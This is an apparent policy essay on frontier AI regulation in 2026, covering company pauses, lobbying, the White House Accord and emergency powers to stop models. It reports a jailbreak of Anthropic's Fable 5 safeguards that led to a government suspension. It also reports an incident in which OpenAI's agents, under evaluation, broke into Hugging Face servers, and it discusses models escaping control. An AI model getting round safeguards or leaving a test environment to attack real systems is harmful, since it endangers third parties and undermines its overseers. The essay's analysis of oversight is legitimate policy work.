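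Anthropic's delay in training its latest model is the best evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure, because no accident forced it. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after a record $81 billion share sale (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and align its models. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei has promised to extend the delay if progress by January is too slow, though smaller research runs continue and will recover some of the lost time.

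*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". By that account, Anthropic seldom has the kind of lead that its February policy requires for a pause, but it accepted the delay anyway.

Developers can evidently accept delays of days or weeks for safety, even when rivals are close. None of the four decisions delayed a company by more than about two months, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if making a model safe took a year.

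### Asking for regulation and lobbying over it

A developer's request for regulation is weak evidence that it would give up profit for safety. In the two-company example, each company earns 10 under a rule that makes both test and 7 without one, so a company that cared only about profit would ask for the rule too. The details of what a company requests are better evidence.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal duties to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire auditors each year and report incidents. The most capable models would eventually need a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Under this proposal, a company in OpenAI's position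 would gain certainty and keep control of its launch dates.

Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers that was weaker than the regulation it has publicly asked for. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the leaked draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents, and let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics doubted that any government would meet the draft's conditions for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed having any national regulator in a private call to President Trump.

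Federal filings for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, on AI and many other issues, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million. Election spending was larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Much less of the industry's money supported safety rules, though Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors them.

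The effect of this money is hard to measure. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. But Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, so the party totals don't show whether it failed. Money can also influence what legislators propose long before anyone votes.

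### A government with its own stake in the race

The US government also buys frontier developers' products, and its interests as a customer may conflict with overseeing them. In May 2026, eight AI companies agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

A large customer can punish a company for keeping its commitments. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to keep its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal court blocked the label, according to an analysis from Fudan University, but other suppliers would still have learned from the dispute that they might be punished for refusing.

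The government's financial interests are mostly in chips. It bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. That December, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, and President Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, so any income was still hypothetical. Neither deal gives the government a direct share in a frontier developer, but both tie it to the industry's growth.

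Rivalry with China is probably the strongest of these interests. The administration's plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of an order on AI oversight in May 2026, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. He signed a revised, voluntary order less than two weeks later.

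Governments can face the same dilemma as companies. If the United States believes that China will not slow down, it has a reason to avoid rules that would slow its own developers, and the Chinese government can reason the same way.

### A common legal minimum

Regulation can change the two-company game by making early release unprofitable. The fine has to exceed 4 if the regulator catches every violation, and 8 if it catches half. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to deter a large developer.

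A legal minimum protects a careful company because its rivals have to bear the same cost. It works best for duties that officials can check, such as completing a set of tests and keeping the full results. If the law required only a month of testing, a company could spend the month on easy tests. Companies would still face commercial pressure to skip precautions beyond the minimum.

A federal minimum standard becomes a maximum if Congress also overrides stricter state laws, as OpenAI proposes. Giving up those laws may be a fair exchange if the federal standard is strong and officials can update it, but it is a bad one if Congress writes a weak standard that companies already meet.

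In summer 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis suggested a private industry regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Frontier AI has no equivalent law or agency, so members of such a body could set their own standards.

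### Letting rivals coordinate

In the example, the two companies could each earn 10 by agreeing to test. American antitrust law may forbid this, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay reduces what customers can buy. A safety motive is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as a way to keep buildings safe.

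In its blueprint, OpenAI makes a modest request for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Such sharing would help with faults that affect several companies, like the misconfigured tests at Irregular. OpenAI's list does not include agreeing on release dates, the step that would resolve the dilemma.

A broader exemption would be riskier, because companies allowed to discuss delays could also use the meetings to protect their prices or exclude newcomers. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a public official to approve each agreement, publishing its terms, and letting the exemption expire. Even then, a company could secretly break the agreement unless someone checked its internal training runs.

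### Amodei's proposal to pace development

Amodei argued in September 2026 that the industry should slow down enough for safety work to catch up, and in November he set out what a federal law might contain. Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government testers or licensed organisations would examine models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government would block training or deployment once a model reached certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security had improved to match. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

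Amodei's plan recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to pressure from investors. This explanation is an inference, but it fits what the theory predicts when a company has to bear the cost alone.

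If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the cycle. A wait of 60 to 90 days adds between a third and a half, if the company can't use the time for other work on the next model. The longer wait would give evaluators useful time to study the new model, but someone would have to confirm that staff weren't secretly using it.

The American lead over China limits how long delays can last. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests suggest 4 to 7 months for models with published weights. Two 90-day waits would use up about six months. Anyone who thinks losing the lead would be disastrous has a reason to prefer short delays or an agreement with China. People who think an uncontrolled AI would be just as bad whoever builds it have less reason to worry about the lead, because in Armstrong and colleagues'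 model, lower enmity between competing teams always reduces the risk.

Hours after Amodei's November announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. UA.News presents the proposal as a response to the same problem. No test can yet reliably measure how much smarter than people a system is, so a legal limit would be harder to enforce than a waiting period.

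### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, as Basu describes it, the companies promised four layers of control and auditing: internal controls, internal teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

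Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering binding rules.

More than two months passed before the signatories had firm dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives those set at a meeting on 3 December:

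- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for these controls, and aims to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the promises easier to check, since journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty, and each company sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. In the two-company game, such a promise changes behaviour only if breaking it would lose the company customers or make stricter laws more likely. The threat of stricter laws is more credible now than when the companies signed, because a new Congress arrives in January.

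The administration's AI task force, which held the December meeting, has divided aims. Trump announced this "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its stated task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead of the world in AI (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). If an auditor recommended a long delay to an American model, the officials following up the Accord would have to weigh that advice against their instructions to keep America ahead.

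## Can a government stop or correct a developer once it finds a danger?

A company that ignores its auditor under the White House Accord does not break the law. A government needs a legal power to make a developer fix a dangerous model or stop using it. The European Union has had one since August 2026. The United States has no such power designed for AI, so officials used one from export law in June 2026.

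### Powers that already exist

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act in stages against the provider of a general-purpose model. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to evaluate it. It can open a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict sales of the model, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.

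If a provider disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €900 million for a company with revenue of €30 billion. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet gone beyond requesting information.

Restricting sales does little about a model that a developer uses only internally. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal work that is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into someone else's servers arguably does affect people's rights, but the Commission would have to establish that.

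The frontier AI laws in California and New York let officials fine large developers but not suspend a dangerous model. A state that wants to stop a model has to persuade a court to block it under some other law, as Florida is trying to do.

### How the US government took two models offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Fable, the consumer version, had safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic had given the US government a preview before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours.

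*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, after the launch, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

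At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The government had given its evidence only verbally, and its letter contained no details.

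On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the flaw, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials obtained this lasting commitment without writing a rule or holding a hearing.

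### Was the order legal?

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, but had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

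Whether the law fits depends on what the government meant to control. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model online. A control on weights would therefore mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might count as technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack, but that would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

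The order went further and covered any use of the models by foreigners. Using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as exporting it. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court ruled on these questions. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the rules that normally let courts review agency decisions.

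### The criticism of "presidential regulation"

Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, describe how presidents regulate the American economy with powers meant for foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. Courts defer to presidents in those areas, so this method receives much less scrutiny than ordinary rules do. Meyer and Sitaraman find it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or normal agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the June order.

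The case fits the description because customers lost a product for reasons they could not examine, and the government reversed its decision in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts international safety efforts. The Center for American Progress considers the government's actions that summer a de facto licensing regime, although the 2 June executive order had ruled out using its provisions to create one.

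In a milder case, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

The administration had no better legal tool for acting within hours, and according to Sacks, it asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering anything. The order also led to new safeguards. But developers can't prepare for a standard they have never seen. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, expect unexplained orders to make companies delay new models. People who want slower development might welcome that, but the delays would have little to do with which models were dangerous.

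### Three proposals for an emergency power

Lawmakers have two bills that would create a power to stop a model, and a private draft from Anthropic, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026.

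| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days | An incident outside structured testing | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
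| Speed | Order takes effect when the developer receives it | Developer reports the incident within 15 days; an order can follow | Depends on the judge |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce; federal court only after a final order | Ordinary court review, unless the final law provides otherwise | A judge has to agree before the model stops |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day | Contempt of court |

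The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a single model, a new model would be exempt because it had no earlier revenue, at the time when officials knew least about it.

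The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it, has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before serving a provisional order, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer applies on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April.

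The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must replace it with a final order that contains written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge the evidence in court only once there is a final order, which the judge can overturn if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

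If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court reviews the evidence. The developer can still bring constitutional claims, but those are about whether the power is valid. Officials could therefore use this bill to impose a stop like the June controls, which lasted 18 days, and lift it before a judge could examine their reasons. They would at least have to state their reasons and notify Congress within three days.

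The bill makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export controls, but officials could avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction. For example, the jailbreak Anthropic described in June might justify citing a national security concern without amounting to a catastrophic risk.

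### Would these powers have helped after the Hugging Face breach?

None of them could have stopped the attack, because it ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. At most, an order could have prevented a repeat, for example by forbidding similar tests until outsiders had checked that the agents could not reach the internet.

The FRONTIER Act could have supported such an order. It covers internal use, and the Secretary can restrict one kind of test or require specified safeguards without shutting down the whole model. A mass break-in by unsupervised agents would probably have been enough for a preliminary determination that a far more damaging attack was possible. A final order would have been harder to justify if OpenAI had contained the agents by then, because it also requires the risk to be imminent.

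The Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the attack, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The Act excludes incidents that arise in structured testing, and the attack began in an evaluation in which OpenAI prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. The Act also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

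Excluding some test behaviour makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and developers might test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep that protection by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so the exclusion would not cover an agent that enters a real company's servers.

Anthropic's draft includes a model escaping its developer's control among the permitted grounds. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that another escape could soon cause a disaster. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That would help the developer's lawyers, but it would not decide the case, because the test concerns future harm. METR and Redwood Research did not publish their investigation until late August, so in July the judge would have had to rely heavily on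 OpenAI's own account.

Going to court need not cause much delay, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The high threshold is the greater obstacle. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, even if Commerce failed to meet the threshold.

### Federal rules and state laws

Congress can override state laws, a step known as pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then tried to limit those laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

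An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued this since the order appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, EPIC objected on similar grounds to a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules already displaced conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act.

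Federal pressure can still affect state law before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notice, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, but they made the old law harder to keep.

The FRONTIER Act would give pre-emption a proper legal basis. Its July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. An earlier draft limited pre-emption to three years, but the July bill has no time limit. It also doesn't define "new", so courts might have to decide whether California could keep enforcing an existing law.

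On 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could lose its 72-hour deadline under the July text but would keep it under Trahan's proposal. Her proposal would also replace a state's 30-day deadline with the federal one. It would be harder to apply to a state that had a shorter deadline but required reports of fewer kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether that state's law was more protective overall.

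The industry's main argument for a single standard is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the group's own assumptions. The group's head, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. That concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but much weaker for laws that apply only to the few companies training frontier models.

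### What the November elections change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan's proposal therefore has a better chance of passing than the July text. Lieu, who will join the House leadership, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before the present Congress ends.

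The majority is too small to legislate alone against united opposition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. An override would therefore need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year when they spoke on a panel on 1 December. States may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports.

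Even a new law would take time to have its full effect. The Kill Switch Act gives officials 90 days to write their rules. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for rules on safety frameworks and independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers' first frameworks and audits would not be due until a year after enactment.

### Who would use the powers?

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of the work under the FRONTIER Act, which creates the post in a single sentence of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the government's existing testing centre and let it pay experts more than normal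 federal salaries.

An office without technical staff might miss a real danger in a developer's report, or treat a minor jailbreak as an emergency because nobody there could reproduce it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making an emergency finding but does not need their agreement, so the Secretary could overrule even a well-informed objection for political reasons.

The administration has similar problems now. The June executive order came without new funding, and the Brennan Center points out that the Commerce Department sent the letter to Anthropic even though the order gave the department only a consulting role.

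### Developers abroad and weights already released

A government can keep a foreign developer out of its market much more easily than it can stop the developer from training a model. The EU's powers cover any company that sells there, and a company that depends on European customers has a strong reason to comply. One with few European customers could leave the EU market and keep training models. American officials would have the same difficulty with a Chinese developer that had no assets or staff in the United States.

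Foreign governments also saw from the June order how much they depended on American decisions. Some allies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access along with everyone else. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* describes renewed calls for European AI systems. If Europe builds them, American emergency orders would affect a smaller share of the world's frontier models.

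Published weights are even harder to control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. No government can recall them once thousands of people have copied them.

The FRONTIER Act tries to cover copies by extending an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone who had independently downloaded the weights could keep using them.

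Even an unreleased model is hard to delete with certainty. Training produces many copies on different machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer could delete every copy, but Barnett argues that it may have no way to prove this to another country. He would therefore restrict dangerous training runs in advance, which would require governments to track large stocks of chips and verify one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development. His point about copying is strong even for people who reject that goal, because an order to stop a model is most useful before the weights leave the developer's premises.

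### The case against broad powers

Officials will sometimes stop a safe model. Suppose they test 40 models and only one is dangerous. Their test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, they get 0.9 correct warnings and 3.9 false ones, so about four in five warnings are false. A temporary stop could still be worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model would prevent more than about five times the harm that a stop causes. When most warnings are false, officials should restrict only the dangerous use, where they can, rather than the whole model.

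Officials could also use the power to punish a company for other reasons. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when the June order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. EFF, a digital rights group, considers the Pentagon's earlier sanctions illegal retaliation and the order part of the same campaign. These facts don't prove why the government issued the order, and it did lift the order quickly. But without a published standard, Anthropic could not show that officials had treated it differently from its rivals.

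The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that people use to create speech. The possibility of retaliation can also discourage criticism. Politico reported that AI executives wanted a formal process but feared the consequences of pressing for one, according to a summary in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

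A government that can stop models can also end up deciding who may use them. If officials approve customers one by one, they can give favoured companies and agencies the best tools before everyone else. Controlling access to the most capable models would also give a government a great deal of influence over the businesses and public services that relied on them.

Supporters of a blocking power have proposed limits on it. Dario Amodei, who called for such a power in an essay published two days before the June order, wants decisions to be based on outside assessment, with protection against favouritism. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates would help prevent an emergency order from becoming permanent, though the Secretary could keep renewing it.

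A judge is the best protection against political misuse. Of the two main proposals, Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge before it can stop a developer, while the FRONTIER Act may allow a 45-day stop without judicial review. Congress could let the Secretary act alone for 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Federal courts already apply the same initial 14-day limit to temporary orders granted without hearing the other side. The judge would still have to assess the technical evidence, so the court would need its own experts, with access to the model and the developer's records.
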